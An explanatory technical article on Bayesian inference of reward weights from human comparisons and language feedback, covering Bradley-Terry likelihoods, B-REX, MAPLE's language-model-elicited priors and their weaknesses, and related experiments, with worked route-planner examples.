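# Language models as priors in Bayesian inference over reward functions from mixed feedback

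## Inferring a reward function from comparisons, and where a prior enters

Reward inference is the task of working out what a person wants from a machine, using what the person does, chooses or says. It is needed because people find it hard to write their wishes down as a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots and self-driving cars as cases where nobody knows exactly what the formula should be, and where even a formula that looks well defined can produce behaviour that no one intended. In the Bayesian version, a system keeps a probability distribution over the possible formulas and revises it as evidence arrives. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on text, are useful here because people also explain their choices, and a method that uses only the choices discards those explanations.

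### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is a record of behaviour from start to finish, such as a route driven or the motion of a robot arm. A reward function is a rule that scores trajectories by how well they serve the person. Much of the Bayesian work builds the score from features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory such as its safety, its duration or its distance from a hot stove. Each feature has a weight that says how much it counts, and the reward function adds the weighted features up:

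R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, φ₁ to φₖ are the features, and w is the unknown list of weights. This is a strong simplification, because if the person cares about something that no feature captures, no choice of weights can express it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) note in *Asking Smarter Questions* that the features may come from an engineer, a learning algorithm, or a language model given a description of the task. They then assume, as most papers do, that a list of candidate features is already available.

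In the example used from here on, a route planner compares two routes by safety and speed, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Route A has safety 0.9 and speed 0.3, and route B has safety 0.4 and speed 0.8. The three hypotheses about the traveller's weights on safety and speed are (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). Under the first, route A scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 and route B scores 0.48. Under the second, both routes score 0.60, and under the third, route B scores higher.

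### From one answer to a distribution

A comparison is a person's statement that one trajectory is better than another. People misjudge, get distracted and change their minds, so a comparison cannot simply strike out every hypothesis that disagrees with it. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from a 1952 paper on the statistics of paired comparisons. It makes the better-scored trajectory the more probable choice, and more so the larger the gap in score:

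P(A is better | w) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

The temperature parameter β is strictly an inverse temperature, so a higher value means less noise in the person's choices. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the trajectory with the higher score. Since β multiplies the score, doubling every weight and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so some convention has to fix the scale. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) scales the weight vector to length 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which applies the method to personalising AI models, instead uses non-negative weights that sum to 1 and infers β together with them. The route example follows the second convention for the weights but fixes β at 5.

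Bayes' rule turns the model of answers into a belief about weights:

P(w | answers) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w)

The last term is the prior, the belief before any data. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the belief after the data. The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor", which is chosen so that the posterior probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the planner starts with a uniform prior, one third on each hypothesis, and the traveller says "A is better".

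| Weights (safety, speed) | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of "A is better" | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The middle hypothesis keeps the probability it had, because it assigns both routes the same reward. The third becomes less probable but remains possible, because a traveller who cares mostly about speed would still give this answer about one time in five.

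How far the belief moves depends heavily on β. With β = 1.6, the same answer would have given only about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.25. β cannot be observed directly, and it varies with the person's circumstances. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) estimated it from a few pilot users who compared driving styles. The average was 1.6 when users only compared and 5.65 when they also had to name the feature behind their preference. These values depend on that study's scale of scores and do not carry over to the routes. The two conditions also used different questions, so the extra thought may not explain the whole difference. A system that overestimates β learns too much from a mistaken answer, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it.

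### Sampling the posterior

With three hypotheses, computing the posterior takes only simple arithmetic. The same approach works for any short list of candidate weights, and *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies it to a robot that must learn, for instance, that water is ten times worse than grass. It quickly becomes infeasible as the number of features grows. Ten candidate values for each of twenty weights make 10²⁰ combinations, and the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule is a sum over all of them.

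Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing the sum. The Metropolis version starts from some setting of the weights and proposes a small random change. It computes likelihood times prior for both settings and divides the new value by the old. This gives the ratio of their posterior probabilities, because the sum cancels. If the ratio is greater than a random number between 0 and 1, the algorithm moves to the new setting; otherwise it stays and records the old one again. After many steps, the share of recorded settings in any region of weights approaches the posterior probability of that region. The output is a long list of plausible weight vectors. Faster variants exist. Variational inference instead fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses this method because early sampling methods could handle only small tasks.

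### Bayesian reward extrapolation and neural reward models

The standard method for learning from comparisons alone is Bayesian reward extrapolation (B-REX), which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020. Earlier Bayesian methods learned from demonstrations and had to find the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward function to evaluate it. For an Atari game, this took more than ten hours of training per candidate. B-REX only has to check whether a candidate ranks the recorded trajectories the same way the comparisons do.

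B-REX first trains a neural network to compress the game screen into a short list of numbers, 64 in the Atari experiments. The network learns partly from the comparisons and partly from side tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting the next screen or guessing which action the player took. B-REX then keeps the network fixed and uses its outputs as the features. It adds up each trajectory's features only once, so scoring a new set of weights takes few multiplications. With 66 comparisons, one for each pair of twelve demonstrations, B-REX drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

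Brown and colleagues trained game-playing agents on the average of these sampled reward functions, and in all five games the agents outscored the best demonstration. The average was badly wrong about one agent in the game Beam Rider, but the spread of the samples revealed the error. This agent did nothing and survived until the emulator timed out. Its real score was zero, but its predicted average reward was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of four partly trained agents. The fifth percentile of its predicted reward, however, was about −1,557, against 31.5 for the trained agent. The comparisons in the Atari experiments came from the true game scores, so they contained no human error. Brown and colleagues say the validity of their bounds depends on accurate preferences, good features and a sampler that explores well.

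Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which did much to turn language models into usable assistants, commonly starts from the same Bradley-Terry likelihood. It trains a neural network to score raw trajectories or pieces of text so that the scores fit the comparisons as well as possible, and the system then learns behaviour that scores highly. The network usually has no named features, and training yields one best-fitting reward function instead of a distribution, so there is no lower tail to inspect. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) observe in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that fitting a single function is a computational compromise, because the full Bayesian update is often intractable.

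### What comparisons leave open

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, point out that a pairwise comparison carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In practice it carries less. In the route example, the traveller's answer removes only about a fifth of a bit of uncertainty, partly because the answer is noisy and partly because one hypothesis makes both answers equally likely.

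This limit also has a geometric explanation. If a person answers without noise and the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can cross a rug or go round it on the way to a goal. A person who prefers the detour rules out the weights that favour walking on the rug. The comparison gives no information about the weight on reaching the goal, because both paths end there and a comparison depends only on how the two trajectories differ.

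The differences between two options cause another problem, because several features usually change at once. Suppose route A is safer than route B, but slower, and also runs along a lake. "A is better" then fits both a cautious traveller and one who likes the view. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of error systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that it got worse when irrelevant features were correlated with relevant ones and when the stated preferences were noisy. A system that optimised the mistaken reward function tended to move into situations unlike its training data, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

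Comparisons can still be a good source of information in principle. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that they leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations or physical corrections. However, the proof allows comparisons between any two trajectories, while demonstrations only rule out alternatives from the same starting point. It also assumes that a person answers enough comparisons. Real people answer a few dozen at most before they tire, so the information in each answer matters a good deal.

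One remedy is to ask people why. Basu and colleagues asked people to compare two driving styles and then say which of seven features was most responsible for their preference. In simulations with up to 40 questions, this recovered the true weights faster than comparisons alone, and in a study with real users, people preferred the car that had learned from the richer answers. Free-form language can convey more, and it doesn't require designers to list the features in advance, as they did here. Yang and colleagues argue that when someone tells a robot to move farther from the stove, the remark implies a preference for a more distant motion over the present one, and also that distance from the stove was the thing most worth fixing out of everything the person might have mentioned. Such remarks are hard to turn into numbers, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning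 from Human Feedback* (2023) attributes to imprecise speech and cultural differences in how people use language.

### Where language enters the formula

Mixed feedback is language together with comparisons or physical corrections, all bearing on the same reward function. Write C for the comparisons a person has made and L for the person's remarks. The Bayesian treatment gives each kind of feedback a likelihood of its own and multiplies:

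P(w | C, L) ∝ P(C | w) × P(L | w) × P(w)

The multiplication assumes that the two kinds of feedback are independent given w, so once the weights are known, learning what the person chose would not help predict what the person said. Jeon and colleagues state this as a condition ("if each observation is conditionally independent given the reward"), while Baur and colleagues assume it. Basu and colleagues call it "a design choice" and explain that it allows a person who picks the wrong trajectory by mistake to still give useful evidence by naming the right feature. But a remark that explains a comparison may repeat the misjudgement behind it, and the product then counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence. The product also leaves out the information in what Jeon and colleagues call the meta-choice, such as a person's decision to speak when a click would have been enough.

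In most comparison-only work, the last factor, P(w), adds very little information. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) starts from a uniform prior. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that a prior may come from domain knowledge, but uses a standard bell curve around zero in its simulations and user studies. The prior in B-REX excludes weights that give the worst-ranked demonstration a negative total and is otherwise flat. These defaults are sensible when nothing is known, but they mean that almost everything learned about w must come from the person's answers.

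An informative prior can reduce that burden. Merker and colleagues build one using earlier demonstrations and a language model. The prior is narrow for features that the person taught well and flat for those the person neglected. The language model estimates from the task description which features are irrelevant, and the prior keeps their weights near zero. In simulation, this approach beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when few questions were asked.

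The person's own words can do more than weed out irrelevant features. Bayes' rule for the remarks alone reads

P(w | L) = P(L | w) × P(w) / P(L)

The remark has already been made, so P(L) is the same number whichever weights are true, and P(L | w) × P(w) equals P(w | L) up to a constant. Substituting this into the formula for mixed feedback gives

P(w | C, L) ∝ P(C | w) × P(w | L)

Belief after hearing the remark, P(w | L), now takes the place of the prior. P(L | w) is the probability that someone with given weights would say this particular sentence, out of all possible sentences. Estimating P(w | L) instead means judging which weights are likely for someone who has just said it, which is much closer to the kind of question one can put to a language model. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) uses exactly this substitution. An elicited prior is one whose centre, spread or samples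 come from prompting a language model in this way. The formula no longer has a separate P(w) because P(w | L) already contains it. The language model's answer will therefore mix what the remark says with whatever the model has learned about travellers in general, and the formula gives no way to separate the two.

In the route example, suppose the language model uses a remark from the traveller to set a prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead of one third each. The answer "A is better" then raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.74 and lowers that of the third to 0.03. If the model misinterprets the remark and sets the reverse prior of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the same answer gives about 0.24, 0.44 and 0.32, and the planner still assigns a higher probability to a hurried traveller than to a cautious one.

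Researchers disagree about which term of the formula a language model should supply. It can take the person's remarks and return the distribution P(w | L) directly, and the comparisons then correct that distribution. It can instead help supply P(L | w), so that the remarks count as evidence about w. This extends to modern models an approach that *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) described as Bayesian regression on what a teacher says. Or it can supply only the features φ, with the weights inferred entirely from people's answers.

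## The language model states the distribution itself

When a traveller tells a route planner "safety matters most", the planner can query a language model for the reward weights that person probably has. MAPLE (Model-guided Active Preference Learning), by Mahmud and colleagues, uses the model's answer as the prior.

Earlier systems had language models write a complete reward function from an instruction. These systems cannot use comparisons, so a misreading of the instruction directly affects the machine's behaviour. MAPLE treats the language model's answer as a first guess. Mahmud and colleagues add comparisons because language models sometimes invent things and may give poorly calibrated numbers for an unfamiliar task.

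With this approach, nobody has to model how people phrase their wishes, which P(L | w) would require. The language model needs no extra training, and most of the MAPLE experiments ran on a small model with a single consumer graphics card. The model can also use background knowledge to interpret a remark. If someone mentions a weekend drive with the family, it can infer that safety and scenery matter more than arriving early, even though the person never gave a number.

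### How MAPLE works

The procedure is a loop:

1. The person describes in ordinary words what they want.
2. The language model turns the description into a set of weight vectors, which represent the initial belief P(w | L).
3. The program shows the person two recorded trajectories and asks which is better. It can pick the pair at random or by a score for how much the answer should teach.
4. The person chooses one. They can add an explanation, or say that the question is too hard to answer.
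5. The program adds the choice to C and any explanation to L. It then draws a new set of weight vectors from P(C | w) × P(w | L) by Markov chain Monte Carlo, and returns to step 3.

An explanation therefore changes the language term of the formula, and the choice changes the comparison term. The loop ends after a fixed number of questions in the published version. Mahmud and colleagues also proposed in their preprint that the person could stop it once the system's predictions look good enough.

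The prompt in step 2 contains a description of the task, the list of features, the person's instruction and a few examples of instructions paired with weights. The examples help set the scale of the weights, because the words "safety matters most" don't determine whether the weight on safety should be 0.8, 8 or 80.

The language model works only with the names of features. A separate mapping model takes an embedding of a trajectory and an embedding of a feature's name, such as "scenic", and returns a number for how well the trajectory fits the name. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a text or a trajectory, so that similar things get similar numbers. When a feature adds up along the trajectory, the mapping model scores each moment separately and sums the scores. Features that depend on the order of events, such as whether a robot wiped the table before or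 after laying it, need an embedding of the whole trajectory from a model that can process sequences.

This division of labour can fail in two ways. The language model may wrongly estimate how much the traveller cares about scenery, or the mapping may rate a motorway as scenic, which can make the route wrong even when the weights are right. The instruction may also mention something that is not on the list. Because the mapping takes a name as input, the program can try it on the new name. If that fails, Mahmud and colleagues suggest collecting a few examples from the person or retraining, but their experiments do not cover this case.

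### A prior from sampled weights

MAPLE has two ways of getting P(w | L) from a language model. One is to ask the model for a weight vector many times and collect the answers as samples. How much the answers vary depends on the model's temperature, an adjustable setting for randomness that is unrelated to β. At temperature zero the model gives practically the same answer each time, while at higher temperatures the answers vary.

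Suppose the planner passes on "safety matters most" ten times. Seven answers are (0.8, 0.2), two are (0.5, 0.5) and one is (0.2, 0.8). These counts give the three answers prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The traveller then says that route A, the safer one, is better.

| Weights (safety, speed) | Uniform prior | After "A is better" | Elicited prior | After "A is better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
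| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

With a uniform prior, the traveller would have to give the same answer three times to raise the probability of the cautious hypothesis to 0.81. Reading one short sentence correctly therefore saves about two answers in this example.

Counting works only while there is a short list of hypotheses. Markov chain Monte Carlo proposes weights that the language model never mentioned, such as (0.73, 0.27), and it needs a value of P(w | L) for each of them. MAPLE calculates one from the distance between the proposal and the samples:

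P(w | L) ∝ exp(−β_L × average distance from w to the sampled weight vectors)

The probability of a weight vector falls as its average distance from the samples grows, and the constant β_L controls how quickly it falls. Mahmud and colleagues allow either Euclidean (straight-line) distance or cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

The designer, not the language model, chooses β_L, and that choice strongly affects how confident the prior is. With the ten answers above, Euclidean distance and β_L = 5, the formula gives the three hypotheses probabilities of 0.66, 0.28 and 0.05, fairly close to the counts. With β_L = 1 it gives 0.41, 0.35 and 0.25, which is close to uniform. With β_L = 20 the first hypothesis gets 0.97. Agreement among the samples also has some influence. At β_L = 5, ten identical answers of (0.8, 0.2) would have given the first hypothesis 0.88 instead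 of 0.66.

### A prior from ranges

The other way is to ask the language model for the lowest and highest plausible values of each weight. P(w | L) is then uniform over the weight vectors whose weights all fall within their ranges, and zero elsewhere.

This takes only one request and is easy to understand, but assigning zero probability outside the stated range is dangerous because no later evidence can raise it. Suppose the language model answers that the weight on safety lies between 0.6 and 0.9, which leaves only the hypothesis (0.8, 0.2). If the traveller weighs safety and speed equally, they can answer a hundred questions that way and the planner will still assign all its probability to (0.8, 0.2). The sampled-weights prior never reaches zero at a finite distance, so enough comparisons can always overturn it.

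The danger grows with the number of features. If each range has a 95% chance of containing the true weight, and the errors are independent, then with ten features all ten ranges contain the true weights only about 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the prior gives the correct weight vector zero probability.

Ranges also treat a weight near the edge as being as likely as one in the middle, and they cannot represent relationships between weights, for instance that a person who cares a lot about scenery probably cares little about time. Mahmud and colleagues point out that the language model could supply the parameters of some other distribution, such as a bell curve. That would remove the hard edges, but a separate bell curve for each weight would still ignore these relationships. In their experiments, sampling weights worked better than asking for ranges in both test environments,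 and all the results they present for MAPLE use sampled weights.

### Ambiguous instructions

The sampled-weights prior cannot keep two competing interpretations of an instruction separate. Mahmud and colleagues do not discuss this weakness, but it follows from their formula.

A traveller who asks for "an easy trip" might want calm roads or a quick arrival. A language model that accounts for both meanings might return (0.8, 0.2) five times and (0.2, 0.8) five times. The straight-line distance between these two vectors is 0.85, so the average distance from either one to the ten samples is 0.42, the same as from (0.5, 0.5). The formula therefore gives all three hypotheses a probability of one third, whatever the value of β_L, even though the language model never returned equal weights.

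If the ten samples split six to four and β_L = 5, the three probabilities are 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. The compromise, which appeared in none of the samples, ranks above the reading that appeared in four of them.

The distance from w to a fixed point is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of w, and so is an average of such distances. The average can have a single lowest point or a flat bottom, but not two separate dips. The prior is a negative exponential of this average, so it has one peak or one plateau. Adding comparisons can't create a second peak, because the log of the prior and the log of the Bradley-Terry likelihood are both concave, and the sum of two concave functions is concave. This argument requires that any weighted average of two allowed weight vectors is also allowed. That is true of non-negative weights that sum to 1, but not of weights scaled to length 1, where Euclidean distance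 can produce two peaks.

Cosine distance gives a worse result in this example. With five samples on each side and β_L = 5, it assigns the three hypotheses probabilities of 0.26, 0.48 and 0.26, so the compromise becomes the most probable.

Before any comparison, the flattened prior doesn't change the recommended route if the planner picks the route with the highest average reward, because the two extreme weight vectors already average to (0.5, 0.5). But it slows learning afterwards. If the planner starts with probability one half on each of the two extreme readings, the answer "A is better" raises the probability of the cautious one to 0.82. With the flattened prior, the same answer raises it only to 0.55, because a third of the prior probability is on a hypothesis under which both answers are equally likely.

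Taking the exponential of each distance before averaging, rather than after, would avoid most of the problem, because each sample would then contribute its own peak. With five samples on each side and β_L = 5, this gives 0.45, 0.11 and 0.45, and "A is better" raises the cautious reading to 0.73. The peaks merge again if β_L is too small.

Another remedy is to collect more evidence about what the words meant. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a demonstration by the same person to help clarify an ambiguous command. But it then fits a single reward model by gradient descent and does not keep a distribution over the remaining interpretations.

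### Experiments with random questions

Mahmud and colleagues compared MAPLE with B-REX, the standard method that learns from comparisons alone. In this part of the study they drew the questions at random, so that any advantage for MAPLE would come from the language and not from better questions.

The first environment was a route planner built on OpenStreetMap, with ten features that included time, speed, safety, scenery, nearby charging stations and suitability for an autopilot. The trajectories came from 200 random pairs of start and destination, with randomly drawn weights. In each of 50 interactions, a simulated person had a true weight vector and a "clear" instruction derived from it, which named the features and gave the rough importance of each. A second set of 50 "natural" instructions conveyed the same information indirectly through everyday talk, such as a driver explaining that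 the family will be in the car and that nobody is in a hurry. After each comparison, the simulated person had a 20% chance of also mentioning whether the car was electric, autonomous or petrol-driven.

The second environment, HomeGrid, is a small grid world in which a robot does household tasks. Its five features all concern things to avoid, such as bumping into furniture or putting objects on the stove. The researchers made 60 trajectories by hand. The simulated person named the feature that had most influenced each choice, which was much more helpful than the occasional remarks about the car in the first environment.

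They measured accuracy as the share of preferences between unseen trajectories that the inferred reward function predicted correctly. They also measured excess cost by planning one behaviour with the inferred reward function and another with the true reward function, then comparing their true costs. The results after five comparisons and natural instructions were as follows.

| Language model | Routing accuracy | Routing excess cost | HomeGrid accuracy | HomeGrid excess cost |
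|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (B-REX) | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.10 | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 1.40 ± 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.34 ± 0.07 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.89 ± 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 3.90 ± 0.66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.86 ± 0.01 | 0.26 ± 0.05 | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 1.00 ± 0.18 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.06 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.14 |

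Every language model improved routing. Excess cost fell by about half with the weakest model and by two thirds with GPT-4o, while accuracy rose by only six to nine percentage points. MAPLE with language alone also outperformed B-REX with ten comparisons on this task, though B-REX gradually caught up as the number of comparisons rose towards 30. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that MAPLE is most useful when a system has to infer the reward function quickly from a few answers.

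The results on HomeGrid are more mixed. For most of the models, accuracy is within the margins of error of B-REX. Mistral 7B, the smallest model, was the most accurate, while Mistral Large 2 had the lowest cost but was much less accurate. GPT-4o mini matched B-REX in accuracy, but its excess cost was almost three times as high, which Mahmud and colleagues attribute to badly wrong weights for certain instructions.

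Accuracy and cost can diverge in this way because accuracy averages over many pairs of ordinary trajectories, most of which even a flawed reward function ranks correctly, while cost depends on the one trajectory that the planner scores highest. A planner searching for the highest score tends to find behaviour that the flawed weights overrate. A few instructions that lead to disastrous trajectories then dominate the average cost. This matters for the case in favour of elicited priors because users will care more about the route they are given than about the share of pairs ranked correctly.

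*Residual Reward Models* (2025) shows a similar failure. A language model writes a reward function once, as a short program. The program then stays fixed, and comparisons train a correction that is added to it. On Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, the language model's program was the best of three starting points. On DM-Control, which includes simulated bodies that must learn to walk, training was slower with the program than with a simple reward for keeping the torso upright. The program used the right quantities for walking (forward speed, upright posture and torso height) but combined them so that standing still earned a reward. The correction had to cancel part of that reward before it could add anything new. So a language model can pick the right features and still get the trade-off between them wrong, and MAPLE relies on the language model for that trade-off.

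### Direction and length of the weights

Mahmud and colleagues also measured the cosine distance between the inferred weights and the true ones. A distance of 0 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, so the inferred weights give the features the right relative importance. For example, (0.8, 0.2) is at a distance of 0.14 from (0.5, 0.5) and 0 from (8, 2).

In routing, MAPLE's cosine distance barely changed as comparisons came in, because language alone had almost determined the direction of the weight vector. Mahmud and colleagues infer that the comparisons mostly calibrated the vector's length. Language also largely determined the direction in HomeGrid, where B-REX remained far off even after 30 comparisons.

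The part about direction is plausible and useful. A user who says "safe and scenic, and I'm in no hurry" directly states how the features rank against each other, which a comparison reveals only indirectly. The part about length needs some care, because doubling every weight never changes which of two routes scores higher. A better length therefore cannot by itself improve the ranking of routes or lead to a better route. Any improvement in ranking must come from the direction, perhaps through changes too small to show in the average.

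The length of the weight vector does matter in two other ways. If β is fixed, a longer vector has the same effect as a higher β. If a designer added the learned weights to a fixed reward for reaching the destination, which MAPLE allows, the length would determine how large a detour good scenery is worth. Cosine distance ignores length, so if the prior uses it, language cannot influence the length and the comparisons alone determine it.

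B-REX predicted choices well even though its weights pointed in the wrong direction. Mahmud and colleagues suspect overfitting. Another possible explanation is confusion between correlated features, which Tien and colleagues studied. A reward function that weights speed instead of time will rank most pairs of routes correctly, failing only on exceptions such as a fast motorway that goes a long way round. An instruction that mentions time can prevent this mistake.

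All these results come from simulated people, whose instructions were accurate because the researchers derived them from the true weights. The experiments therefore test whether a language model can recover weights from an accurate description, but not how it performs when people describe their own wishes badly. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous or noisy feedback can limit MAPLE's performance, and they list studies with real users as future work.

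### A later test on real choices

MAPLE uses language models from 2024, which newer models have since surpassed. Nobody appears to have published a replication with current models or with real users. Some later systems have changed the design. *QuickLAP* (2025), for example, uses remarks to shape the prior and also gives them their own likelihood.

The closest successor, *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026), keeps the language model as the source of the prior. It had a language model state the trade-offs of individual consumers, then tested the resulting priors on choices real people had made. The seven datasets cover travel in Switzerland and London, cars in the United States and China, electric vehicles, beer and credit cards. Most of the choices are survey answers about hypothetical options, but the London data record actual trips.

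They handle the problem of scale by asking the language model for quantities with natural units. For a Swiss traveller, the language model estimates how many francs the person would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30 francs, a minute saved is worth half a franc, so the weight on a minute of travel time is half the weight on a franc of cost. The prior is a normal distribution centred on these weights, and the person's choices update it through a likelihood that extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. When money isn't a sensible unit, as with the disguised credit-card data, the language model instead rates each option's attributes from −100 to 100.

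In this set-up, the language model receives a description of the task and, optionally, a profile with facts such as age, income and the purpose of the trip, but no remark from the person. *Agentic-Priors* therefore isolates what the language model has learned about people in general, which P(w | L) mixes with the remark.

Before any of a person's choices had been observed, the language model's prior, given a profile of that person, predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformative prior. The largest gain was on the London trips, from 21.6% to 61.9%, although the uninformative prior did worse there than random guessing (25%). The profile often contributed little. On four of the seven datasets the prior was slightly more accurate without it, and Arcanjo and colleagues conclude that most of the value comes from the language model's knowledge of the task. MAPLE's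 comparison with B-REX does not include a similar condition, in which the language model is given the task but no instruction. Part of MAPLE's advantage might therefore come from general knowledge about drivers and households rather than from interpreting what the person said.

Arcanjo and colleagues also tried both of MAPLE's sources for the spread of the prior, and neither worked as well as a fixed width. On the Swiss data, they had to widen the language model's stated ranges about 16-fold before the system learned from choices as fast as it did with a fixed, generous width. They then asked the model for each person's trade-offs eight times and used the scatter of the answers as the width. After six observed choices, this gave a log-loss of 0.765, against 0.624 for the fixed width. Log-loss penalises a system for giving a low probability to what the person chose, so lower is better. Arcanjo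 and colleagues explain that the scatter reflects randomness in how the model generates text, not how uncertain it should be about the person. They settled on one width for every weight and dataset.

These findings are a serious problem for MAPLE's range prior and less of one for its sampled-weights prior. A bell curve that is far too narrow still gives a little probability to values far from its center, so choices can slowly correct it, but a far too narrow range with hard edges will often permanently exclude the true value. This may be one reason ranges did worse in MAPLE's own experiments. In the sampled-weights prior, β_L prevents the distribution from becoming too narrow even when all the samples agree, but the width then depends heavily on a constant that somebody has to choose, as Arcanjo and colleagues had to choose theirs.

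Arcanjo and colleagues repeated the test on three datasets with seven other models, and nearly all came within a few points of the main model's accuracy. The exception was Gemma 3 12B, which stated implausibly large sums of money. On two of the three datasets, its log-loss was worse than that of an uninformative prior. As with GPT-4o mini in HomeGrid, a model can be useful on one task and harmful on another, and its stated numbers can't be used to tell which before the person starts to choose.

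The elicited prior's advantage in accuracy also faded quickly. On the London trips, the electric vehicles and the beer, the uninformative prior caught up after a single observed choice, although the elicited prior still had the better log-loss. On the Swiss travel, American car and credit-card data, the elicited prior was still two to four points more accurate at the last step that all the participants reached.

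## Language feedback as evidence: modelling what a person would say

A system can keep a traveller's remark separate from the language model's assumptions about travellers in general by using the likelihood P(L | w) instead of an elicited prior. The remark then counts as data, just as a comparison does, and the prior P(w) can come from another source, such as a survey of local drivers or the traveller's earlier trips.

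Suppose a cautious traveller, with weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on speed, would say "safety matters most" 70% of the time. A traveller with equal weights would say it 20% of the time, and a hurried one 5%. With a uniform prior, the remark raises the probability of the cautious hypothesis from 0.33 to 0.74. If the planner serves a business district where half of all travellers are hurried, its prior might be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With the same likelihoods, the posterior probabilities are then 0.62, 0.27 and 0.11. The likelihood also depends on what else people might have said. If every traveller says "safety matters most" out of politeness, the remark is equally probable under all three hypotheses and doesn't change their probabilities.

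Jeon and colleagues model all feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which a person picks an option with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories. For a remark, they are all the things the person could have said, and a "grounding" function links each possible sentence to the behaviour it describes. A likelihood of this kind also makes language easy to combine with other evidence. Baur and colleagues' method works with any type of feedback for which someone can write down a likelihood, without hand-tuning the balance between types. They worked out likelihoods for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and the moment at which a person stops the machine.

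Language is harder to model than these other kinds of feedback because nobody can list every sentence a person might have said. Working systems therefore replace the sentence with something simpler, and they differ mainly in what they use instead.

### Praise as a measurement

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, by Theodore Sumers and colleagues, reduces each remark to a number ζ for how positive it is and a list f of the features it concerns. The likelihood treats the first as a noisy measurement of the second:

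ζ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₖwₖ + noise

The noise is Gaussian with variance ½. If the prior on the weights is also Gaussian, so is the posterior, and Bayesian linear regression gives its mean and covariance exactly, without sampling.

Sumers and colleagues tested this in a game where a robot had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. The teacher could see the values but the learner could not. The features were the nine combinations of colour and shape, and each feature's weight had a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.

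Suppose the robot collects two pink squares and two blue circles, and the teacher writes "Good job". The remark names no feature, so the program applies it to what the robot has just done. It sets f to 0.5 for pink squares, 0.5 for blue circles and 0 for everything else. A ready-made sentiment analyser scores the text between −1 and 1, and the program multiplies the score by 30. If the result is 13, the update raises the estimates for pink squares and blue circles from 0 to 12.5. This is above the highest value in the game, but the robot only needs the estimates to rank objects and identify which to avoid.

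The standard deviation of the average of the two weights falls from 3.5 to 0.7. For each weight separately, it falls only from 5 to 3.6, because the teacher may have been pleased about either kind of object. The program also tracks how the two estimates are linked, so if the teacher later writes that blue circles are bad, the estimate for pink squares rises to account for the earlier praise.

Other remarks need a different f. "Top left would have been better" is about the objects in that corner, while "I think Yellow is bad" is about a colour directly. A small classifier trained on 685 hand-labelled messages identifies the form of each message, and word lists pick out the corners, colours and shapes.

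This literal version ignores what people leave unsaid. A second, "pragmatic" version adds two assumptions about how teachers talk. It treats a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and it lowers the weights of features the teacher did not mention, assuming that people talk about what is useful.

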